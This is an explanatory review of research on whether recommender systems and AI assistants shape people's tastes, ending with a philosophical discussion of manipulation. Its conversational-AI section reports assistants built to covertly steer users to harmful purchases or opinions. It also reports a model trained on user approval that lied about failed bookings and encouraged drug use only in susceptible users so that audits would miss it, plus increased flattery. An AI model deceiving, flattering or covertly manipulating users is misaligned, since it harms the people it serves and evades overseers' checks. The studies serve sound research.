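Nguyen and colleagues (2014), in *Exploring the filter bubble*, studied this question on the film site MovieLens. They excluded each user's first 15 ratings and any from the three months after those, because people might have been rating films they had seen years earlier. They divided the remaining ratings into blocks of ten and used the site's tags to measure how similar the films in each block were. They then compared users who had taken recommendations in at least half of their blocks with users who had never taken any.

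The films that the site recommended and the films that people rated both became more alike over time, but the range narrowed less for people who took recommendations than for people who ignored them. Nguyen and colleagues inferred that narrowing is a natural part of developing preferences and that recommenders may slow it down. *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?* (Rystrøm, 2023) describes the narrowing as small and repeats a criticism that the comparison leaves out everyone between the two groups.

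The difference between the groups could easily be a selection effect. Someone who joins MovieLens to catalogue her horror collection has little use for recommendations and will rate more and more horror, while someone who wants variety may look for recommendations. To rule this out, the site would have to show recommendations to a random half of its new members and compare the two halves a year or two later.

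Anderson and colleagues found the opposite association on Spotify. They represented songs as arrows, with songs that often share a playlist pointing in similar directions, and gave each listener a score:

score = average similarity between each song she played and the average of all her songs.

A lower score means more variety. Someone who plays nearly identical songs scores close to 1, while someone who splits her time equally between two songs whose vectors are at right angles scores about 0.71.

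For almost everyone, "programmed" listening was less varied than the listening people chose for themselves. Programmed listening included personalised playlists and radio stations, but also charts and playlists made by editors, so algorithms did not choose all of it. Comparing two kinds of listening by the same person rules out differences between people as the explanation, but the result could still reflect differences between the occasions on which they listened. The Spotify engineer, for example, played sleep music at night and funk by day.

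Narrow programmed listening also doesn't mean that a person's listening as a whole has narrowed. Suppose a listener's playlist contains only piano music and she chooses only funk. If the two styles are at right angles, each half of her listening scores 1 but the whole scores 0.71, so the playlist has made her listening more varied.

Anderson and colleagues also compared people's listening in July 2018 and July 2019. People whose listening had become more varied had moved towards their own playlists and away from programmed music. Programmed music may have kept their listening less varied, or they may have become more curious and started making playlists as a result. The researchers say they can't tell whether recommendations caused any of these differences.

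The study included a randomised experiment that tested ways of ordering songs in playlists. Personalised ordering helped people with narrow tastes more than people with broad ones. This gives narrow listeners more reason to rely on recommendations, which makes selection a more plausible explanation. A better test would remove personalised playlists for a random group of subscribers for several months and compare everything they played with what other subscribers played, including after the playlists returned. The Spotify podcast experiment randomised people and found less varied listening with personalised recommendations, but only for podcasts and only briefly.

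The answer also depends on how researchers measure narrowness. Mok and colleagues found that younger listeners played fewer new tracks per hundred plays than older listeners, yet listened to a wider range of styles. Someone who repeats the same ten songs from ten genres would score high on range of styles but low on new tracks. This may partly explain why the MovieLens and Spotify results differ, since people rarely rate the same film twice but play the same song many times.

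Comparisons over time can also mislead because people with unusually broad or narrow tastes tend to move towards the middle anyway. *Algorithmically Created Cultural Tastes*, a 2025 conference abstract, reports that recommendations narrowed the listening of people with broad tastes and somewhat broadened the listening of people with narrow ones. In Anderson and colleagues' data, the correlation between a listener's variety scores a year apart was 0.56. With that correlation, someone who starts two standard deviations broader than average will, on average, be only about 1.1 standard deviations broader a year later. Researchers would need a comparison group with the same starting tastes and no recommendations to show that the algorithm caused any of the movement.

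### Listeners who moved to another state

Researchers have used house moves to study musical taste as well as preferences for grocery brands. In *Environmental Changes and the Dynamics of Musical Identity*, Way, Gil and colleagues (2019) used the records of 16.4 million Spotify listeners in the United States, most of whom had not moved. They sorted the 10,000 most-played artists into 200 genres and described each listener by the share of their plays in each genre.

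To look for quick effects, the researchers paired each of 592,716 people who changed states in the summer of 2017 with someone of the same gender and age group who stayed behind. By that autumn, the movers' listening had not shifted detectably towards what was typical of their new state or away from what was typical of their old one. Compared with the people they were paired with, 49.9% of movers had become more like their old state in their listening and 50.1% less like it.

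The records didn't go back far enough to show older moves, so Way and colleagues inferred them from where people spent Thanksgiving and Christmas. Someone who lived in Texas but listened from Ohio on at least two of three holidays had probably moved from Ohio. The researchers paired movers with people who had stayed in the old state, which gave 469,935 pairs. Of the movers, 64% still played music closer to their old state's than to their new state's. But in 57.5% of pairs, the mover's listening leaned more towards the new state than the stayer's did. If moving had no effect, we would expect about 50%, so there was a small shift.

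The new surroundings may not have caused the shift, since a country music fan might move to Tennessee partly for the music. The effect could also be larger than it appears, because guessing where people came from by where they spend the holidays gives the wrong answer for some who visit a partner's family. Better evidence would come from people whose employers assigned them to a state, with records of their listening before the move and for years afterwards.

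Movers' grocery purchases changed much faster, probably because a new state has different shops, while Spotify offers the same songs everywhere. Way and colleagues suggest that streaming makes tastes more durable by letting people take their music with them. Movers also keep the same recommender, which has learned from what they used to play. The study is therefore evidence that moving does little to change musical taste, but it doesn't show that changing the recommendations would also have little effect.

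Way and colleagues also found that people were especially likely to play music released when they were between 10 and 20 years old. If tastes form mainly at that age, research on adults could miss much of a recommender's influence. An experiment that randomly gave teenagers different recommendations, then compared their tastes both at the time and in adulthood, would be much more informative than another study of people who moved at 35.

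### Leaving a favourite category on Amazon

If a company gains by making its customers predictable, as Russell's claim suggests, customers might find it harder over the years to move away from a favourite category. Rystrøm looked for this trend in Amazon book ratings from 1998 to 2018, using a measure called barrier-to-exit. Rakova and Chowdhury (2019) had devised the measure in *Human self-determination within algorithmic sociotechnical systems* and tried it on MovieLens.

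The measure starts with a score for each category in each period:

score for thrillers = sum of (stars given × how well the book fits the category).

It then compares each score with the user's recent average. A user counts as having changed her preferences if her score rises more than two standard deviations above the average and later falls more than two below it. Her barrier-to-exit is the sum of the scores in between. Scores of 5, 4 and 5 give a barrier of 14, while a single score of 5 gives a barrier of 5. A larger sum is meant to show that she had to give the system more evidence before it could detect the change.

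After adjusting for how many books people rated, Rystrøm found that the barrier grew by about 1.8% a year, or 43% over 20 years. The result covers just over 50,000 of the roughly 15 million reviewers in the original data. These 50,000 had all rated more than 20 books, and Rystrøm acknowledges that such active users may not resemble other customers. The measure also leaves out anyone whose reading never changed, so it would miss a reader whom Amazon had kept on thrillers for 20 years.

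Even for these reviewers, the recommender may have had nothing to do with the trend. The barrier is a sum of star ratings, so it rises if reviewers rate more generously. Reviewers who give 4.4 stars where earlier reviewers gave 4 will have barriers about 10% higher, other things being equal. The early years also contain few observations, and Amazon probably learns more from browsing and purchases than from ratings. Rystrøm concludes he did not find a "smoking gun".

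Comparing Amazon with a bookshop that collected similar ratings but made no personalised recommendations would help show whether recommendations raised the barrier. If the barrier rose at the bookshop too, changes in reviewers or books would be the likelier cause. Amazon could run a stronger test by switching off personalisation for a random group of customers. Both comparisons would measure only how long a reader's ratings took to change, so they wouldn't show whether she still liked thrillers.

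### How people get used to new music

Some mere-exposure experiments found that liking rises with repeated exposure and then falls. Researchers at Deezer looked for the same pattern in ordinary listening. *Discovery Dynamics* (Sguerra, Tran and Hennequin, 2022) reports that interest in new songs rose over the first few plays, peaked and then declined. Interest in classic rock, which most listeners presumably knew already, declined from the start.

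*Ex2Vec* (Sguerra, Tran and Hennequin, 2023) models how a listener's interest in a song changes with repeated plays, using songs released in August 2022 and plays up to that December. It counts a listener as interested if she played more than 80% of the song, and it groups listener-song pairs by total plays. In every group, about 62% of plays passed the 80% threshold at the start. That share rose and then fell in the three groups with at least 17 plays, but fell without rising first in the group with 5 to 16.

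Repetition may have caused the rise, but grouping people by their eventual number of plays could produce much the same pattern. Suppose listeners' interest in a song drifts up and down for reasons unrelated to repetition. Those whose interest rises keep playing the song and end up in the high-play groups, while those whose interest falls soon stop and end up in the low-play ones. The high-play groups will then show interest rising and eventually running out, even though playing the song had no effect on anyone's interest in it.

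Ex2Vec gives each listener and song a starting distance, which shrinks with each play and recovers as time passes:

distance = starting distance − λ × sum of 1/√(time since each play + c).

λ sets how strongly plays affect the listener, and c limits the effect of very recent plays. The distance can't fall below zero. With invented values of λ = 1 and c = 3, plays one hour and six hours ago reduce the distance by 1/√4 + 1/√9 ≈ 0.83. Four days later, the same two plays reduce it by only about 0.2. In the model, interest peaks at an intermediate distance, so a song can be too unfamiliar or too familiar.

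The model correctly predicted whether people would play most of a song about 64% of the time, on a measure where guessing would score 50%. Assuming that people would repeat what they did last time scored 60%. The improvement is real, but a model can predict plays slightly better without being right about why people play songs.

The model also assumes answers to the questions that matter most here. In it, the effect of a play always fades, and playing one song never brings the listener closer to another. Sguerra and colleagues had a good reason for the second assumption, since discovering the Rolling Stones needn't make anyone like the Beatles less. But with these assumptions, the model can't show a lasting taste for a new genre. To find out whether repetition causes the curve, a service could randomly assign listeners to hear a new song 5 or 20 times, and later offer them a choice between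 that song and a comparable one.

*Familiarizing with Music* (Moscati, Afchar and colleagues, 2025) studied whole styles instead of single songs. It combined a survey of 4,070 Deezer users with a year of their listening and sorted tracks into 128 clusters. A cluster counted as new to a listener if they had played nothing from it in the first six months. People tended to enter a new cluster through tracks that were more popular than its average and less typical of it. Over their first ten tracks, they moved towards less popular and more typical ones.

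The average choice may change between people's first and later tracks because their tastes develop, as when someone starts with a famous jazz hit and works her way towards more representative albums. It could also change without any individual changing, if people who only wanted the hit stop after one or two tracks and keener listeners play the later ones. Researchers could check for this by following only people who reached ten tracks.

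The recommender could also produce the pattern. Aridor and colleagues argue that recommenders suggest popular titles when they have little evidence of what a person wants. A system with no data on someone's taste in jazz might therefore start her on the hits and offer more typical tracks as it collects data. Analyzing tracks that people had searched for by name would reduce this problem, and randomly varying the order of the tracks would reduce it further.

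The survey gives some evidence that people differ in how much they explore before any recommendation reaches them. Listeners who said they were keen to learn about unfamiliar styles explored about 8.5 new clusters in the week after the first six months, compared with 7 among the least keen. However, the correlation was only 0.06, so a person's answer is a poor predictor of how much they explore.

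### Audits with automated accounts

Researchers can avoid selection by creating the users themselves. In what Rystrøm calls a "sock puppet" audit, they program fake profiles to use a service in a controlled way. For example, they could open two identical new accounts, have one play jazz every day and the other pop, and compare the recommendations after a month. With enough pairs to average out chance, any consistent difference would come from what the accounts had played. Rystrøm notes that researchers have used such audits to study whether recommenders lead people towards radical content.

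These audits measure exposure, meaning what a system would show to someone who behaved in a certain way. They can't measure changes in taste, because a program has no tastes, and the jazz account still plays jazz on the thirtieth day only because it was programmed to.

The results also depend on the script. An account that always clicks the top recommendation might reach extreme videos after ten clicks. A person with a 50% chance of following each recommendation would follow all ten only about once in 1,000 attempts. People may also search for something else or close the app, and their history would change what the system offered them.

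Audits are more useful for finding realistic recommendations to test on people. Researchers could record what the service recommends to the jazz account over a month, then randomly assign volunteers to hear either that music or a neutral selection. Some weeks after the listening ended, the volunteers would choose between unfamiliar, unlabelled tracks, as a test of whether their tastes had changed.

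## Experiments with conversational AI

Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models, programs that learn to write replies from huge amounts of text. An assistant can recommend jazz, as a music service can, but it differs from a ranked feed in ways that could matter for taste. It can give a listener reasons to try an album, which may change her beliefs about jazz as well as her options. It can adapt during the conversation, suggesting a piano trio if she says she dislikes saxophones. She can also ask it to choose for her, and then she may never see the alternatives. Like companies that train feeds on clicks, an assistant's developer may train it on users' approval, such as thumbs up and thumbs down.

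Most experiments on conversational AI measured beliefs or single decisions, and few checked whether an effect lasted beyond the session. The experiment closest to musical taste had 14 participants.

### An assistant with a hidden goal

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested how easily an assistant can steer people towards a bad choice. The 233 participants each made three decisions, either about purchases (such as a fitness tracker) or about emotional problems (such as a conflict with a close friend). Each decision came with a description of an invented user's needs and four options, one good and three harmful. The harmful purchases were a product that might not exist, one that exceeded the user's budget, and one with a low price but a costly subscription. Participants rated the options on a ten-point scale, talked to an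 assistant for at least ten turns, and then rated them again.

All the assistants ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and had the participant's scores on a short personality test. One was told to help the user. A manipulative one was told to steer people towards a particular harmful option, with a scoring system that gave it 100 points for success, 50 for any other harmful option and none for the good one. Another had the same goal and a list of psychological tactics, such as charm, guilt and false urgency.

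In the table, the two columns on switching give percentages of decisions, and the last two columns give percentages of participants.

| Decisions | Assistant | Switched to a harmful option | Switched to the good option | Found it helpful | Mentioned signs of a hidden motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases | Neutral | 28.3% | 31.7% | 97.5% | 0% |
| Purchases | Manipulative | 61.4% | 5.3% | 86.8% | 13.2% |
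| Purchases | Manipulative, with tactics | 59.6% | 4.4% | 78.9% | 28.9% |
| Emotional | Neutral | 12.8% | 28.2% | 87.1% | 2.5% |
| Emotional | Manipulative | 42.3% | 11.7% | 86.4% | 8.1% |
| Emotional | Manipulative, with tactics | 41.5% | 13.0% | 75.6% | 9.7% |

(The paper's abstract gives 35.8% for harmful switches with the neutral assistant on purchases, but the effect sizes in the results match 28.3%.)

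People who talked to a manipulative assistant ended up rating its target 0.34 to 0.68 standard deviations higher than the neutral group did, and the good option 0.54 to 0.84 lower. The list of tactics did not lead to more harmful decisions.

Most participants seem not to have noticed the manipulation, but the evidence for this is indirect. Sabour and colleagues did not ask about hidden motives. They only counted participants who mentioned such motives in their comments, so some may have had suspicions and not written them down.

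The comparison also exaggerates how much harm the manipulative assistants did, because the neutral assistant was helping people find the good option. A group that rated the options twice without talking to any assistant would have given a better baseline.

These results show changes in single decisions, probably caused by changes in belief. Participants were judging unbranded products for a fictional person, so their own tastes mattered little. A participant might rate the subscription product higher because the assistant had drawn attention away from its cost. The researchers took no later measurements, so we don't know whether people would still have favoured the harmful options the next day.

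### Writing with an opinionated assistant

An assistant can also influence people who haven't asked for its advice. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. One group wrote alone. The other two used a writing assistant, based on OpenAI's earlier model GPT-3, that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. Hidden instructions made the assistant argue for social media with one group and against it with the other.

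People who wrote with an assistant were about twice as likely as people writing alone to argue for the side it favoured. Convenience explains some of this, because the effect was largest among people who finished quickly. But the effect was still clear among those who spent four to six minutes on the post. On average, people wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestions.

Their opinions also shifted, though by less. In a survey after the task, 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant said social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. Each assistant shifted opinions by about 0.2 standard deviations. Only 10% of people who already agreed with the assistant and 30% of those who disagreed noticed that its suggestions were unbalanced.

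Jakesch and colleagues asked people only after the task what they had believed before it, because stating an opinion beforehand might have made them stick to it. Even these recalled opinions differed between the groups, by about 0.14 standard deviations. People may have remembered their old opinions as closer to their new ones than they were, in which case asking people whether an assistant has changed their minds is unreliable. Or the groups may have differed slightly from the start, in which case the assistants' real effect was smaller than 0.2.

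The assistants affected what people wrote from the first sentence, so they don't seem to have won people over gradually by argument. *Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests another explanation. People writing with an opinionated assistant accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant had already filtered the ideas they saw. Someone who sees both good and bad in social media could write a favourable post because the assistant showed her only the good points, and then report a more favourable opinion. For this to happen, only the set of ideas she was considering would have to change. *Reactive Writers* presents this as a hypothesis, since its evidence is not strictly causal.

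The 2023 experiment surveyed people's opinions about social media within minutes of the writing, so it can't show whether the new opinions lasted. It also didn't measure whether people enjoyed social media any more or less.

### Value priorities after a short conversation

*Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, September 2026) tested assistants that had not been told to take a side. In this preregistered study, 200 American adults each wrote advice for three people facing real dilemmas, such as whether to move to another city for a better-paid job when a partner liked the current one.

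All participants wrote the first and third pieces of advice without AI. For the second, 150 talked for up to ten minutes with GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash, which had instructions to help them think without recommending anything. The other 50 read a fixed text, compiled by the researchers from the same three models' outputs, that restated the considerations in the dilemma.

After each piece, participants filled in a questionnaire about their values, the broad goals that guide people's choices. The researchers grouped the answers into four scores, each relative to the person's own average rating, and combined them as

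personal focus = (4 × openness to change + 3 × self-enhancement) / 7 − (conservation + self-transcendence) / 2.

Self-enhancement covers goals such as achievement and power, conservation covers security and tradition, and self-transcendence covers concern for others.

Compared with people who read the fixed text, those who talked to an assistant moved towards personal focus by 0.43 points with ChatGPT, 0.38 with Claude and 0.31 with Gemini (0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations). Self-enhancement rose by about 0.56 points, which contributed 3 × 0.56 / 7 ≈ 0.24 points to the shift. Raw ratings for self-transcendence, which reflects caring about others, changed little. Its relative score fell mainly because people rated other things higher.

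After the third task, the differences from the control group were between −0.06 and 0.08, too small to distinguish from zero. The shift had therefore disappeared by the next task, in a session that typically lasted about half an hour. About a third of the gap closed because the control group's score rose by 0.11 between the second and third tasks. The scores of the groups that had talked to an assistant fell by 0.20 to 0.26, not quite back to where they started.

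Rahman and colleagues think the conversations made some values more prominent while people were forming a judgment, and this wore off. That seems right, and it is closer to a change in what people had in mind than to a change in their preferences. The effect could still matter to someone who asks an assistant about a job offer and replies to the employer straight away. The conversations also took almost four minutes longer than reading the text, so the extra time spent thinking may explain some of the effect.

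The effects of deliberate persuasion can last longer. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment by Teng and others in which five-minute chats with a chatbot designed to shift people's moral judgments changed those judgments for two weeks, while neutral chats had no effect. They also cite lasting reductions in belief in conspiracy theories after conversations with a language model. In both cases the model gave people arguments about particular questions, which they may have remembered, whereas participants in the values study were given no arguments for caring more about success.

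Over a longer period, people's wishes about AI itself seem fairly stable. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) went back to 530 people who had written a few sentences in 2023 about how they wanted AI to behave. When they saw their old statements again in 2025, 92.0% agreed that these still reflected their preferences. By then, the share who used language models every day had risen from 5.3% to 32.3%. Only the wish for personalised guidance became significantly more common, rising from 42.2% to 49.8% of participants.

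This is some evidence against the idea that using AI quickly changes what people want from it. But 46.8% of participants edited their statements, though usually slightly. People may also readily agree with something they know they wrote, so a stricter test would ask them to write a new statement before seeing the old one. The follow-up covered only about a third of the original 1,500 participants and had no comparison group that avoided AI.

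### Letting an agent choose

If someone delegates her choices to an AI agent, what she watches and reads can change even if her tastes stay the same. In *The Basic B**** Effect*, Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents choose as people do. Their first study used the records of 1,000 Facebook users. GPT-4o repeatedly chose between two pages that a user followed, without being told that she followed them. A generic agent received no information about her, while a personalised one received her age, her gender, ten other pages she followed and a summary of her posts. The researchers compared the agents' choices with random picks from the same pairs.

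Both agents favoured popular pages. In the full dataset, 12,353 people followed Eminem's page and 69 followed Edith Piaf's. An agent that picks Eminem for someone who follows both makes that person look more like everyone else. The effect was small, at 0.21 standard deviations for the generic agent and 0.08 for the personalised one. The personalised agent also chose pages on a narrower range of topics.

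In the second study, 348 people chose 10 to 15 items each from lists of 150 films, books and podcasts. Agents running on GPT-5-mini chose the same number for each person. Some agents were generic, and others were personalised with a summary of the person's past ChatGPT messages. The generic agents' choices were 2.2 standard deviations more mainstream than people's own. The personalised agents' choices were 0.74 standard deviations less mainstream, but slightly less varied on one of two measures. Delegating to generic agents therefore made choices less distinctive in both studies, but delegating to personalised agents did so only in the first.

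Although the personalised agents made less mainstream choices overall, people who picked unusual items themselves were generally no more likely to get unusual items from their agents. The exception was agents that had seen the person's own choices of the same kind, such as the films they had picked.

Matz and colleagues also varied the order in which people saw the lists. Some people saw a random order, and others saw an order set by ChatGPT, with or without information about them. The order made almost no difference to how distinctive or varied people's own choices were. Letting an AI choose for people may therefore change what they consume more than letting it rank their options. However, everyone could browse all 150 items, whereas an assistant in conversation usually names only a few.

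Assistants' recommendations can be quite predictable. In *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs*, Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues (2026) put 2,070 questions on ten topics, including electric cars, universities and weekend trips, to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. The questions reflected nine kinds of user, such as people on a budget or concerned about the environment. On average, each model's most common brand or place for a topic appeared among its first five recommendations 70% to 76% of the time. Tesla appeared in about 90% of answers about electric cars.

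The researchers also compared how often the models recommended American and European options, using

log ratio = ln[(American recommendations + 0.5) / (European recommendations + 0.5)].

For weekend trips, GPT-4o's average was 1.71, so it named American cities about 5.5 times as often as European ones (e^1.71 ≈ 5.5). All of Gemini's ten most frequent suggestions were American. DeepSeek's average was −1.00, so it named European cities about 2.7 times as often as American ones.

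Some of these patterns are less worrying than they sound. Tesla is an obvious name for a list of five electric car brands, and a model might reasonably guess that someone asking in English about a weekend trip lives in the United States. The researchers ran the tests in March 2025, and developers have since released new models. But the audit shows that many people with different needs could hear the same few names. If people then bought those brands for years, they might come to prefer them, as the study of people who moved house suggests.

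Neither the audit nor the delegation experiments measured changes in taste. The audit had no human participants, and nobody in the delegation experiments had to watch or read what the agents chose.

### Training on approval

An assistant that learns from users' approval could learn to flatter or mislead them. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested this with simulated users, whose messages and ratings came from other language models. In each round, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, talked to these users. The researchers then trained it to give more replies like those that had earned a thumbs up and fewer like those that had earned a thumbs down.

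The model learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds, despite earlier safety training. When a booking system failed, the model told users their booking had gone through. In conversations modelled on therapy, it encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or steal.

In another version of the therapy conversations, only 2% of users rewarded this encouragement, and their background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in these users while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It did so even when the descriptions gave no hint of gullibility.

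Targeting like this is hard to detect. If 2% of users are susceptible, a check of 50 random conversations would include none of them about 36% of the time (0.98^50 ≈ 0.36). The model trained with 2% susceptible users also scored no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

The remedies that Williams and colleagues tried worked only partly. Adding safety examples helped little, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations stopped the lies about bookings, but the assistant then began talking users out of booking at all. The researchers found similar problems when they trained Google's Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

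Most of this behaviour doesn't depend on changing anyone's preferences. The therapy conversations lasted a single turn, so the model gained only by giving susceptible users what they already rewarded. This is closer to the simpler explanation of why feeds serve extreme content than to Russell's claim.

One setting came closer to Russell's mechanism. Simulated users asked whether to try something risky, such as smoking, and those who tried it enjoyed it and gave higher ratings later in the conversation. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made users more likely to try it. But the set-up concerns a single action, and the researchers acknowledge that it is unrealistic. Extending the training horizon to up to ten steps did not clearly increase harmful behaviour, perhaps because the training became unstable.

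Kirk and colleagues have since tested the effects of such training with real people. They trained another Meta model, Llama 3.1 8B, on ratings that people had given to AI replies in 2023. 530 of those people later compared the trained versions with the original, without knowing which was which, and preferred the trained ones.

A separate language model, GPT-5.4, scored the replies on several traits from 1 to 10. The table shows how much training changed three of these scores, and how many more points out of 100 people gave a conversation for each extra point on the trait. Multiplying the two gives a rough idea of how much each trait added to the ratings, if the traits caused the higher ratings.

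| Trait | Change from training | Rating points per point of trait | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific, concrete answers | +0.46 | 4.88 | 2.2 |
| Flattery and excessive agreement | +0.50 | 2.25 | 1.1 |
| Behaving like a friend | +0.63 | 1.11 | 0.7 |

Greater specificity therefore seems to explain more of the trained models' appeal than flattery does. Still, people did reward flattery, and training increased it. The study shows that training on approval changes a model, but it does not show that a flattering model changes the people who use it.

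The study by Kirk and colleagues also gives a reason for caution about experiments with simulated users. The researchers had GPT-4o play each participant using that person's profile. When the simulated users held their own conversations, they ranked the study's four models correctly overall but picked an individual's favourite only 32% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. When they judged the participants' real conversations instead, they picked the favourite 40% of the time but swapped the top two models in the overall ranking. The 2024 experiments are therefore poor evidence about how many real users would respond as the simulated ones did.

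### An assistant with its own taste in music

An agreeable assistant may not help much when someone wants to broaden their taste. In *Beyond Serendipity* (Moribe and Ushiama, 2026), 14 people built playlists by exchanging song recommendations with chat agents. Each person tried one agent with musical preferences close to their own, one with quite different preferences and one with none set.

People felt that their interests had expanded more with the agent with similar tastes (an average rating of 5.21) than with the one that had no preferences (4.43). Some complained that the agent without preferences accepted their suggestions too readily. The agent with different tastes averaged 4.64, which was not significantly higher than the one without preferences, though a few people liked it best.

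This is weak evidence. The difference between 5.21 and 4.43 was statistically significant only because Moribe and Ushiama tested for a change in one direction. Testing for a change in either direction would give a p-value of about 0.09, above the usual limit of 0.05. The researchers also did no follow-up and relied on people's own impressions. Someone could feel that her interests had expanded simply because she had learned about new songs.

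A larger study could test whether the conversation itself affects taste. Researchers could give everyone the same songs but randomly assign only some people to have the conversation, then compare the two groups' choices between unfamiliar tracks a month later.

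## When influence on taste is discovery and when it is manipulation

The people who built playlists with chat agents reported that their interests had expanded. Some may have found songs they would have enjoyed years earlier if they had heard them, while others may have started to enjoy a kind of music they didn't like before. *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023) similarly distinguishes between users revealing their preferences to a recommender and constructing preferences as they use it.

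Strictly speaking, discovery means finding something you would already have liked. If a jazz listener hears Bill Evans and loves him at once, she has learned something about herself that was true the day before. If she comes to love him only after thirty plays over a month, it is clearer to say that the listening formed a new liking. If we said instead that she had discovered a hidden capacity to enjoy him, every acquired taste would count as a discovery, even a love of slot machines, because people can only acquire tastes they have the capacity for.

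That doesn't make forming a liking worse than discovering one. A piano teacher who openly trains a pupil's ear changes the pupil's taste, and few people would object. Manipulation can also lead to discovery. Suppose a friend manipulates the listener by lying that a concert has nearly sold out, and she rushes to buy a ticket and discovers a band she would always have loved. Whether she was manipulated depends on how he influenced her, not on whether the liking was new to her.

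### Hidden influence

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how they make them. An influence is covert if the person is unaware of it and could not easily discover it by trying to work out what was affecting them. One of the paper's examples is a psychiatrist whose adverts appear only to people who seem to be depressed, at the times of day when they probably feel worst. People who see the advert can judge what it says but have no way to tell why it has appeared now.

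Susser and colleagues do not count nutrition labels as manipulative, because labels help people think about what they eat. But they think a cafeteria plausibly manipulates its customers by putting healthy food at eye level, although the benefit might justify it. The top row of a streaming service's home screen works in much the same way. Research on AI often relies on the same idea. For example, *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) distinguishes manipulation from persuasion largely by manipulation's tendency to be covert.

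Some manipulation is open, however. In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk borrows a case from the philosopher Moti Gorin in which Adams and Wilson are competing for a promotion, and Wilson is a recovering alcoholic. Adams drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and describes the pleasures of being drunk, making no secret of what he wants. Wilson relapses and loses the promotion. Susser and colleagues suspect that open temptation is usually a failed attempt at hidden manipulation, and argue that people can allow for an influence once they know about it. But Wilson knew what Adams was doing and drank anyway. Someone watching autoplayed videos late at night may also know what is keeping her there.

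Requiring manipulation to be hidden also has a practical drawback. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, points out that under this test, influence stops counting as manipulation once it is exposed. This encourages companies and regulators to tell users to be more alert when they should be changing what the company does.

Hidden influences can also be harmless. For example, nobody manipulated the people whose shopping slowly changed after they moved to another state, even if few of them noticed. Susser and colleagues can accept this because their definition of manipulation requires intent. That makes it harder to apply to a recommender that learned to exploit a weakness without anyone at the company planning it.

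### Misleading someone, or not caring whether one does

Another common idea is that manipulation bypasses a person's reasoning. Taken literally, this definition covers little besides hypnosis and a kind of subliminal advert that probably doesn't work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) notes that if every influence other than argument bypasses reasoning, dressing up for a job interview counts as manipulation.

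The philosopher Robert Noggle proposed a narrower test in 1996, under which a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that apply to them. A belief falls short if it is false, attention if it dwells on something of little relevance, and an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation. Shakespeare's Iago, who fills Othello with false beliefs and baseless jealousy, is the classic case. An assistant would also be manipulating a shopper if it kept her talking about a tracker's low price so that she overlooked the subscription.

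Nagging is a counterexample, because a teenager who nags his parents for a phone needn't deceive them about anything. Noggle therefore later widened his account to cover any influence that works by inducing a mistake, including the mistake of acting against one's own better judgment. The wider account covers Wilson, who drinks although she knows she shouldn't, but it fits the teenager less well, because parents who buy the phone to get some peace may be choosing sensibly.

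Taste creates a further difficulty, because it is unclear what a mistaken liking would be. The listener can be wrong that all jazz is loud, but once she enjoys a quiet piano trio, it is hard to call her enjoyment a mistake. Under Noggle's test, a service that lies to get her to listen is manipulating her, but the test is little help in judging one that plays the trio until she likes it.

Klenk considers influence manipulative if it aims to be effective and its method wasn't chosen to show the person reasons. The test works well for automated experiments on websites, where software tries several designs and keeps the one that sells most. The winning design may make it tiresome to cancel an order, even though the site's owner never meant to trick anyone. Klenk also applies the test to recommenders. He argues that a system functions manipulatively, whatever its designers intended, if it selects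 content to hold attention rather than to give people reasons for what to buy or believe.

This test may cover too much. A songwriter who repeats a chorus because it sticks in people's heads is choosing what works, but she doesn't seem to be manipulating anyone. Hearing a song may itself be the best reason to like it, but then a recommender that plays people songs is also showing them reasons, and it no longer counts as manipulative under the test. Klenk accepts that he needs to say more about what showing someone reasons involves, and that his test might classify every generative AI system as manipulative.

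### Interests and reversibility

Critics of recommenders often ask who benefits. Franklin and colleagues point out that companies design commercial recommenders with the platform's interest in mind. If influence is manipulative whenever it serves the influencer at the other person's expense, then a shop's chatbot manipulates people when it steers them towards costly subscriptions.

But having an interest in the outcome isn't enough to make influence manipulative. A bookseller earns money from every sale and may still recommend a novel because she thinks the customer will love it. Influence can also be manipulative without such an interest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and a friend who uses a manipulative tactic to stop her. He does it for her sake and may be right to, but an honest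 way would have been better. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) makes the same point about AI systems, which may use manipulative means to promote healthier behaviour or learning.

Susser and colleagues argue that even well-meant manipulation does harm, because the person no longer understands why he acts as he does. They suggest that someone whose lifelong bad habit suddenly disappeared would be pleased but might also be confused and suspicious. *Autonomy and online manipulation* replies that manipulation is compatible with full personal autonomy, so critics need evidence that online manipulation reduces it. That seems a reasonable demand, but it doesn't excuse the manipulator, since lying to someone is usually wrong even if she remains fully able to run her own life.

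Another possible test, how easily a person can undo the change, mostly measures how much is at stake. The listener has less to fear from the service if she can delete jazz from her profile and be rid of it within a week than if it takes years. But a swindler who refunds his victim still manipulated her, and someone who learned to love opera from her grandmother may be unable to stop loving it even though nobody manipulated her.

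### Approval afterwards

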